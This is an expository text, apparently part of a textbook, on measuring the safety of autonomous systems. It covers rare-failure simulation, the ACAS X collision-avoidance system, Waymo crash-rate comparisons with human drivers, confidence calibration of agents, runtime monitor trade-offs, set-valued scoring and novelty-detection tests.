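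Suppose the delivery robot can hit a pedestrian only if the path is icy, which happens on 1 in 100 trips, and the pedestrian stops suddenly, which happens on 1 in 1,000. When both happen, the robot hits the pedestrian half the time. If the two events are independent, the collision rate is 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 5 per million trips. An ordinary simulation of 10,000 trips would probably contain no collisions. If the evaluator instead gives each event a probability of one half, about 2,500 trips will have both and about 1,250 will end in a collision. Each collision has a weight of (0.01 × 0.001) / (0.5 × 0.5), or 0.00004, so the estimate is 1,250 × 0.00004 / 10,000, which is again 5 per million. Its standard error is about 2.6% of the estimate, and ordinary simulation would need nearly 300 million trips to be as precise.

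That precision describes only the sampling error. If people are ten times as likely to stop suddenly on ice as elsewhere, the real rate is about 50 per million, and neither the estimate nor its standard error will reflect this.

Importance sampling works well only if the evaluator knows roughly which events lead to failure. Adaptive stress testing searches for them. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015). A learning algorithm controls the random events in a simulator, such as a pilot's manoeuvres, and is trained to make the system fail. Its reward at each step is the logarithm of the chosen event's probability, and a large penalty is subtracted if the run ends without a failure. The logarithms add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so maximizing the reward favours the most likely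 sequence that ends in failure. On a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, the method found near-collisions more effectively than random simulation, and the ones it found were more likely to occur.

A search for the most likely failure sequence gives engineers examples to study, but not a failure rate. The probability of that sequence is only a lower limit on the total probability of failure, because many other sequences may also end in failure. The search also calculates likelihood from the simulator's distribution, so a sequence that is almost impossible in the simulator may be common in reality.

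### ACAS X

The prototype was ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers wrote the rules for its predecessor, TCAS, largely by hand. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) describes the design of ACAS X, which models an encounter as a Markov decision process. The state includes the difference in altitude, each aircraft's vertical speed, the time until the aircraft are close horizontally and the current advice to the pilot. The model assigns a large penalty to a near-collision and small penalties to alerts and changes of advice. A computer works backwards through the states to find the best advice in each, and stores the results in a table that the system uses in flight.

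This decision model is deliberately simple. For example, it treats the aircraft's future vertical accelerations as random noise, although real pilots follow clearances and level off at assigned altitudes. The designers therefore tested the table in a different and more detailed environment, an encounter model that MIT Lincoln Laboratory had built from radar recordings of American air traffic. The main safety measure is the risk ratio:

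risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system / probability without it

A near-collision here means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes 90% of the risk, after counting any near-collisions that its own advice causes. In simulations, the designers found that ACAS X could reduce collision risk compared with TCAS while giving fewer alerts.

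A risk ratio depends on the mix of encounters, just as the robot's failure rate depends on the weather. Suppose a new system has a risk ratio of 0.05 when both aircraft keep a steady vertical speed and 0.40 when one of them manoeuvres late. An older system has ratios of 0.12 and 0.30. These invented figures show how the comparison changes from one encounter model to another:

| Share of baseline risk from late manoeuvres | New system | Old system | Change in risk |
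|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.085 | 0.138 | −38% |
| 30% | 0.155 | 0.174 | −11% |
| 50% | 0.225 | 0.210 | +7% |

If a fifth of pilots ignore the advice, the ratios in the first row rise to 0.268 and 0.310, and the improvement shrinks from 38% to 14%. Testing with several encounter models, such as ones for American and European airspace, is therefore more informative than running more simulations with one.

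Engineers can check ACAS X without relying on a random model of encounters by replaying recorded flight paths and counting how often it would have alerted. This works well for measuring unnecessary alerts, which are fairly common. It is less useful for estimating collision risk, because the recordings contain few near-collisions and some of the pilots had already reacted to TCAS.

Flight tests, which the US Federal Aviation Administration began in 2013, include real sensors, radios and pilots, but a programme can stage only a limited number of encounters. By the rule of three, even 100 encounters without a failure would give an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. The mix of staged encounters may also differ from the mix of real ones.

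In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) proved which advice is safe under stated assumptions about how the aircraft move, then compared their results with a version of the ACAS X table. In some situations, the table's advice conflicted with their results. A proof of this kind covers every situation that fits its assumptions, however rare, but does not show how often each occurs.

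### Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, now has enough mileage to compare most kinds of crash directly with those of human drivers. Waymo (2026) published its latest update on 24 September. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The rates below are crashes per million miles on surface streets, regardless of fault:

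| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo shows its own intervals as error bars on a chart. The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts that Waymo's figures imply (3, 183 and 80), and they treat the human benchmark as exact. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) gives intervals for each type of crash over an earlier total of 56.7 million miles. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections showed the largest total reduction, 96%, with an interval of 87% to 99%.

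Waymo reports a reduction of 100% in serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, because it had none there. The rule of three shows how different the evidence is in the three cities:

| City | Miles (millions) | Upper bound per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.142 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.347 | 0.22 |

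The bound is less than a third of the human rate in Los Angeles but higher than the human rate in Atlanta, so Waymo could still be worse than human drivers there. These counts may be incomplete, because Waymo leaves a crash's status as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small to detect a significant difference. Its total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only to a record with no deaths and uses a national rate that includes freeways.

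The overall reduction also depends on where the cars drive. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, and Waymo's reduction there is 90%. If the fleet split its miles evenly between Los Angeles and Phoenix, with the same crash rates in each city, the overall reduction would be 68% instead of 82%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently compared the crashes of driverless cars and human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) explain in *Rise of the machines* that driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the companies' account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe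 for only 22% of 736 crashes.

Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is a 68% reduction, with an interval of roughly 60% to 76% if we again treat the human rate as exact. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, and an increase of 4% in Austin. The Austin figure means little because, as Collision Repair Mag notes, Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, a distance in which one would expect about two crashes at the average human rate.

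### The dispute over the human benchmark

Much of the disagreement is about which drivers to compare the cars with. Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives in the same areas, including drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, and argues that this shows how its cars change safety on today's roads. Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that comparing new, sensor-laden cars with the average car mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Streetsblog SF (2026) calls the human standard far too low.

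Insurance data partly answer the objection about old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of vehicles. For property damage, the reductions were 88% and 86%. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference. No similar figure exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that condition.

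Waymo weights the human crash rate by how much its cars drive in each part of a city, the same reweighting as for the robot in rain. This adjusts for location but not for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Waymo also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be smaller but still about 74%.

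Empty vehicles are harder to adjust for. Driverless cars often travel empty, while a human-driven car always has a driver who could be hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the more serious crashes of several driverless fleets with human ones. Someone was injured in 65.6% of the human crashes and 28.1% of the driverless ones. Among driverless crashes with people in the car, the figure was 43.8%. Occupancy therefore accounts for about 42% of the gap, although trips with and without passengers may also differ in route and speed.

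If Waymo's injury crashes rose in the same proportion as in Jang's data (from 28.1% to 43.8%), its reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 72%. This estimate is rough because it applies a ratio from several fleets to one company. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by a similar amount. This is a good argument that its cars avoid serious impacts, but part of the reduction in injuries probably still comes from empty seats.

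Deciding which crashes count also adds uncertainty. Teoh and colleagues say that reading every account by hand is unsustainable as fleets grow. Jang used a language model instead. When Jang added or removed details that should not affect whether a crash is reportable, the model's classification changed in about 18% of cases. Towing is also a poor sign of severity, because companies often tow a driverless car that is barely damaged but cannot resume driving. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was.

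None of these corrections seems large enough to reverse the overall result for the streets and years in the data, but that result may not apply to freeways, snow or a new version of the software. Waymo's figures combine all the versions it has used, and the company relies on a separate safety review to approve each new one. By the rule of three, a new version would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash to establish with 95% confidence that it is no worse than the human benchmark. At the fleet's recent pace of roughly 50 million miles in three months, that would take just under four weeks if every car used the new version. A version only as safe as human drivers would have about three serious-injury crashes in that time, on average.

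## Measuring whether a system notices that its model is wrong

The failure rates so far assume that the system attempts every task. But a system that can tell when it is likely to fail may be usable even with a poor model. Suppose a delivery robot would fail on 30 of 100 trips. If it recognizes 25 of these in advance and asks a person to make them, only five deliveries fail. A robot with a better model might fail on only 15 trips, but if it never asks for help, all 15 of those deliveries fail.

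### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Many systems state a confidence c for each task, a number between 0 and 1 that should equal the probability of success. Let y be 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Evaluators commonly use three figures to compare the two over N tasks:

- Calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |average c in group b − success rate in group b|, where each group b contains n_b tasks with similar confidence.
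- Area under the ROC curve (AUROC) = Pr[a random success has a higher c than a random failure] + ½ Pr[the two are equal]. It measures discrimination, and is 1 if every success has a higher confidence than every failure and 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to success.
- Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)², where lower is better.

The following three agents each succeed on 70 of 100 tasks:

| Agent | Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
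|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70% on every task | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Selective | 90% on 50 tasks (45 succeed), 50% on the rest (25 succeed) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Overconfident | 100% and 90% on the same two groups | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.255 |

The constant agent is perfectly calibrated, but it reports the same confidence on every task, so its confidence can't help decide which tasks a person should take over. The overconfident agent is more useful, even though it has the worst Brier score. If a person takes over the 50 tasks where its confidence is lower, the agent succeeds on 90% of the others. Its operator can also use past results to correct its confidence, reading 100% as 90% and 90% as 50%. Correcting the constant agent's confidence this way wouldn't help distinguish its successes from its failures, because every task would still have the same number.

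The Brier score combines both qualities with the success rate ȳ:

Brier score = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − separation + miscalibration

Separation is the average squared difference between each group's success rate and ȳ, and miscalibration is the average squared difference between each group's confidence and its success rate. The overconfident agent's score is therefore 0.21 − 0.04 + 0.085 = 0.255. The first term makes it hard to compare agents with different success rates. An agent that succeeds on 98% of tasks and always states 98% scores about 0.02, although it cannot identify any of its failures.

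Small tests inflate the measured calibration error. A perfectly calibrated system that is tested on ten tasks at each of ten confidence levels, from 5% to 95%, will have a measured error of about 0.10 on average through chance alone.

### When and how to ask a language-model agent

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that newer models are better calibrated but not consistently better at discrimination. It asked each agent for a confidence score from 0 to 100 after the agent finished a task, because people who use a model through a standard interface have no other method available. A score given after the task comes too late to prevent an error such as a wrong refund.

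*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) instead has the agent state its confidence at every step, which should match the probability that the whole task will succeed. It also warns that a score pooled over all steps and tasks reflects differences in difficulty as well as foresight. Suppose an agent states 90% on 100 easy tasks, of which 90 succeed, and 30% on 100 hard ones, of which 30 succeed. Its pooled AUROC is 0.81, but its AUROC within each group is 0.5. This agent's confidence can help someone decide which tasks to assign to it, but not when to interrupt a run.

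Stated confidence can poorly predict whether a conclusion would survive reanalysis. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) had a supervising agent review data analyses and estimate how often a reanalysis with slightly different, reasonable choices would give a more positive answer. The Spearman correlation between the estimates and the actual frequencies was only 0.34 when the data contained a real effect, and 0.18 when they did not.

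Estimating confidence from a model's internal activity may work better than estimating it from the model's output. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026), it consistently did for three coding models on tasks in Bash, SQL and Python. It requires access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial models lack.

### What a monitor gains and what it costs

A runtime monitor is a component that watches a system while it works and stops it when something seems wrong. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, measure its effects with one score for safety, S, and another for progress on the mission, M:

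- Safety gain = average of S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)
- Residual hazard = average of S(perfect model) − S(with monitor)
- Availability cost = average of M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the unmonitored system.

Suppose a system runs 1,000 missions and its model would fail in 50 of them. A monitor stops 40 of these 50 missions, along with 95 of the 950 sound ones. If each failure counts as a loss of 1 in safety and each sound mission stopped as a loss of 1 in progress, then the safety gain per mission is 0.04, the residual hazard 0.01 and the availability cost 0.095. The monitor catches 80% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of sound missions, but only 30% of its stops were needed (40 out of 135). The monitor is worth having if one failure does more harm than losing about 2.4 sound missions.

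The share of stops that are needed falls as failures become rarer. If the model failed in five missions and the monitor had the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would stop four failures and about 100 sound missions, so about 4% of its stops would be needed. Operators may start to ignore such a monitor, even though it distinguishes failures from sound missions as well as before.

The three figures also depend on how the evaluator defines safety and progress. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that had to brake when a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. They ran the scenario 53 times with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast dropped too low or if detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next.

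| What the evaluator counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of the pedestrian detector in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor prevented only about four of eight collisions and cut availability by 80%, although measured frame by frame it seems to remove three-quarters of the hazard with little downside. One false alarm ends a run, so even a low false-alarm rate per frame can end most runs early. If each of 220 frames had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, only 11% of runs would finish without one.

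False alarms can also make a system less safe. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for drones that have to make an emergency landing in a city. The monitor re-examines each possible landing area at a higher resolution and rejects those that seem to contain roads or buildings. Its safety gain was 0.805 and its residual hazard 0.195 when judged on individual areas, but 0.108 and 0.212 when judged on where the drone actually landed. If the monitor rejects every area, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, which may be more dangerous than landing in a good area that the monitor wrongly rejected. An evaluator therefore has to score what the system does after an alarm, including stopping in a bad place, as the DoorDash robot did in the middle of a police operation.

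### Answers that are sets or intervals

A system can also express doubt by giving a set of possible answers, such as "pedestrian or cyclist". A set that contains every label is always correct but gives no information, so the evaluator has to decide how much credit a correct set should get depending on its size.

One way to score a set of k labels is to give it 1/k if it contains the correct label and zero otherwise. In *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*, Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011) object to this with an example of two physicians. One always lists every possible disease, and the other always names a single disease at random. Both get the same average score, but the first does not pretend to know the answer. The first also gets the same score every time, which a risk-averse person will prefer.

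Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, therefore combine the 1/k score with the decision maker's aversion to risk. Two common versions, u65 and u80, give a correct pair 0.65 and 0.80. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification*, give a general formula for a correct set:

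score = (1/k) × [α + (1 − α)/k]

Setting α to 1.6 gives u65, and setting it to 2.2 gives u80.

| Labels in a correct set | 1/k | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

A single-label system that is right 70% of the time scores 0.70 on both u65 and u80. On u65 it beats a system that always returns a correct pair, but on u80 it loses. The right measure depends on how useful a correct pair is to users.

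The value of caution also depends on how many decisions are judged together. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient, who cares about one diagnosis, with an online trader, who cares about the day's total. Over many decisions, good and bad guesses average out, so the cautious system's advantage shrinks towards zero.

Their experiments compared an ordinary classifier with a cautious version that could return both labels in two-label problems. On artificial data with 25 training examples, the cautious version returned both labels in 20% of cases, and the ordinary one was right in 64% of those. With 100 examples, the figures were 4% and 54%, so the cautious version had become better at picking out cases where the ordinary one was almost guessing. On a real data set, the ordinary classifier was right in 59% to 65% of the cases where the cautious version returned both labels, depending on the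 amount of training data. The cautious version did slightly better overall when returning both labels scored 0.65, but would have done slightly worse at 0.60.

These scores treat all wrong answers alike, although mistaking a pedestrian for a shadow is much worse than the reverse. Tran and colleagues extend them to account for how serious each error is. In their example, a drone that names the wrong plant disease can still earn credit if its answer leads the farm to call the right expert. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) proposes an adjustable trade-off between accuracy and precision that applies to predictions given as single answers, probabilities or sets.

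For an interval that should contain the truth with probability 1 − δ, a standard score is:

interval score = width + (2/δ) × distance from the interval to the true value

A 90% interval can be scored by adding its width to 20 times the distance from the interval to the true value. The distance is zero if the true value lies inside the interval, and lower scores are better. Suppose a robot gives a 90% interval of 10 to 20 minutes for a delivery. That interval scores 10 if the delivery takes 15 minutes and 10 + 20 × 2 = 50 if it takes 22. An interval of 0 to 60 minutes scores 60 in both cases.

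### Planners that assess their own chances

A planner can estimate its confidence by simulating its own policy. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, develop this idea as factorized machine self-confidence, which they divide into five indicators:

- Outcome assessment: how likely the policy is to produce good enough results.
- Solver quality: how close the policy comes to that of a trusted planner.
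- Model and data validity: how well the decision model fits experience.
- Alignment: how well the task description matches what the user wants.
- Past experience: how earlier attempts at similar tasks went.

They have worked out detailed methods for only the first two. For outcome assessment, the planner runs its policy many times in its decision model and records the total reward z of each run. An evaluator sets the lowest acceptable reward, z*. The indicator compares the average gain above z* with the average shortfall below it:

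outcome assessment = (G − L) / (G + L), where G is the average of max(0, z − z*) and L is the average of max(0, z* − z)

The indicator ranges from −1, when every run falls short of z*, to 1, when every run exceeds it. If half the runs earn 25, half earn −5 and z* is 0, then G is 12.5, L is 2.5 and the indicator is 0.67.

Policies with the same expected value can carry very different risks. A policy that earns 2 or −1 with equal probability averages 0.5, as does one that earns 1 in 99% of runs and −49 in the rest. An operator who wants to avoid rare disasters would also need to see the tail of the distribution.

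The solver indicator helps explain a poor forecast. Israelsen and colleagues simulated a delivery vehicle that has to reach its destination before a pursuer catches it. In one case, the roads offered a good chance of escape, but the outcome assessment was −1 because the planner had not finished computing its policy. More computing time could fix that problem, but it would not help if the road network had no escape route.

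People seem able to use these reports. In an online study that Israelsen and colleagues describe, 255 participants decided whether to approve or cancel simulated deliveries. Those who saw both the outcome and solver reports completed more deliveries on average than the other groups. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) describes similar results from a later experiment with a physical robot, which runs 100 simulations per task and reports its confidence in five grades, from "very bad" to "very good".

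### Confidence computed inside a wrong model

When a planner estimates its confidence by simulating its policy in its own model, any errors in the model can make that estimate wrong. The delivery robot will report 90.4% confidence on route A even if its real success rate there is 73.7%, and a calibration test in a simulator with the same wrong slip rate will not reveal the difference.

The indicators partly check one another, because doubt about the model also casts doubt on the outcome assessment. But Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that most of the data still come from the agent's own version of the task, so they recommend comparing forecasts with actual results, for instance by the Brier score. The model indicator needs records of real tasks, so a robot cannot use it before its first delivery in a new place.

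The surprise index partly solves this problem because it compares the model with what the system observes. It is the total probability the model assigns to all outcomes no more likely than the one that occurred. A low value means the model explains the observation poorly. *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023) applies the index to self-assessment. Israelsen and colleagues describe robots that recompute their outcome assessment when the index falls.

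Suppose the robot crosses 300 segments of route A. The model predicts three slips, but if the real slip rate is 0.03, there will be about nine. The surprise index for nine slips is about 0.004, which is strong evidence against the model. But the robot needs about 34 deliveries to cross 300 segments, and nine of those will have failed by then.

The index also misses some errors entirely. If a model is so vague that no outcome is unlikely under it, the index will never be low. If the error is in route B's slip rate and the robot always takes route A, the error will never produce a surprising observation. If the car's representation of the road is the same with and without an ambulance behind it, a monitor that receives only that representation cannot detect the ambulance, though a separate siren detector might.

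### Novelty tests

Evaluators can also start a trial under normal conditions, change the environment partway through, and see whether the system notices. DARPA, the US military research agency, did this in its SAIL-ON programme. According to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023), the programme concentrated on novelty that violates the assumptions in an agent's model of the world.

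The main measures cover detection, delay and recovery:

- The detection rate is the share of trials in which the agent reports the change without having raised an earlier false alarm.
- The detection delay is the number of changed tasks up to and including the one where the agent reports the change, so the best possible value is 1.
- The reaction performance is the agent's success rate after the change divided by a baseline agent's success rate before it.

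The detection rate depends on when the evaluator introduces the change. An agent with a 2% chance of a false alarm in each game has an 82% chance of completing ten normal games without one, but only a 36% chance of completing 50. Its maximum detection rate therefore falls from 82% to 36%, even if it notices every change immediately. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) measures false alarms separately, in the unchanged environment. A short average delay can also mislead if it covers only successful detections, because an agent that notices only obvious changes may report them quickly.

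*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a Monopoly-playing agent in the programme, which faced changes including different rents, new types of property and a rearranged board. Suppose the baseline agent wins 50% of normal games, while the agent under test wins 90% before a change and 60% after it. Its reaction performance is 60/50, or 1.2, although it has lost a third of its wins. Dividing 60 by the agent's own earlier 90 gives 0.67, which describes the damage better. Either ratio can also rise without the agent adapting if the change makes the game easier.

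*NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, measures recovery by the success rate on the last tasks after a change, when the agent has had time to adapt. Recovery after many failures may be good enough in a game but not in a vehicle.

Some scores also give credit for stopping. In the military scenario in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), an agent scores 1 if it recognizes the change and wins, 0.5 if it recognizes the change and aborts, and 0 if it fails. An agent that maximizes this score will abort when its chance of winning is below 50%. That threshold is probably too low if failure would kill people. The agent may also calculate its chance of winning with the model that the change has made wrong.

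The evaluators kept the details of the changes from the Monopoly agent's developers, so the developers could not program responses in advance. But a high score, like a score over a plausible set, still covers only the kinds of surprise that the evaluators thought of.
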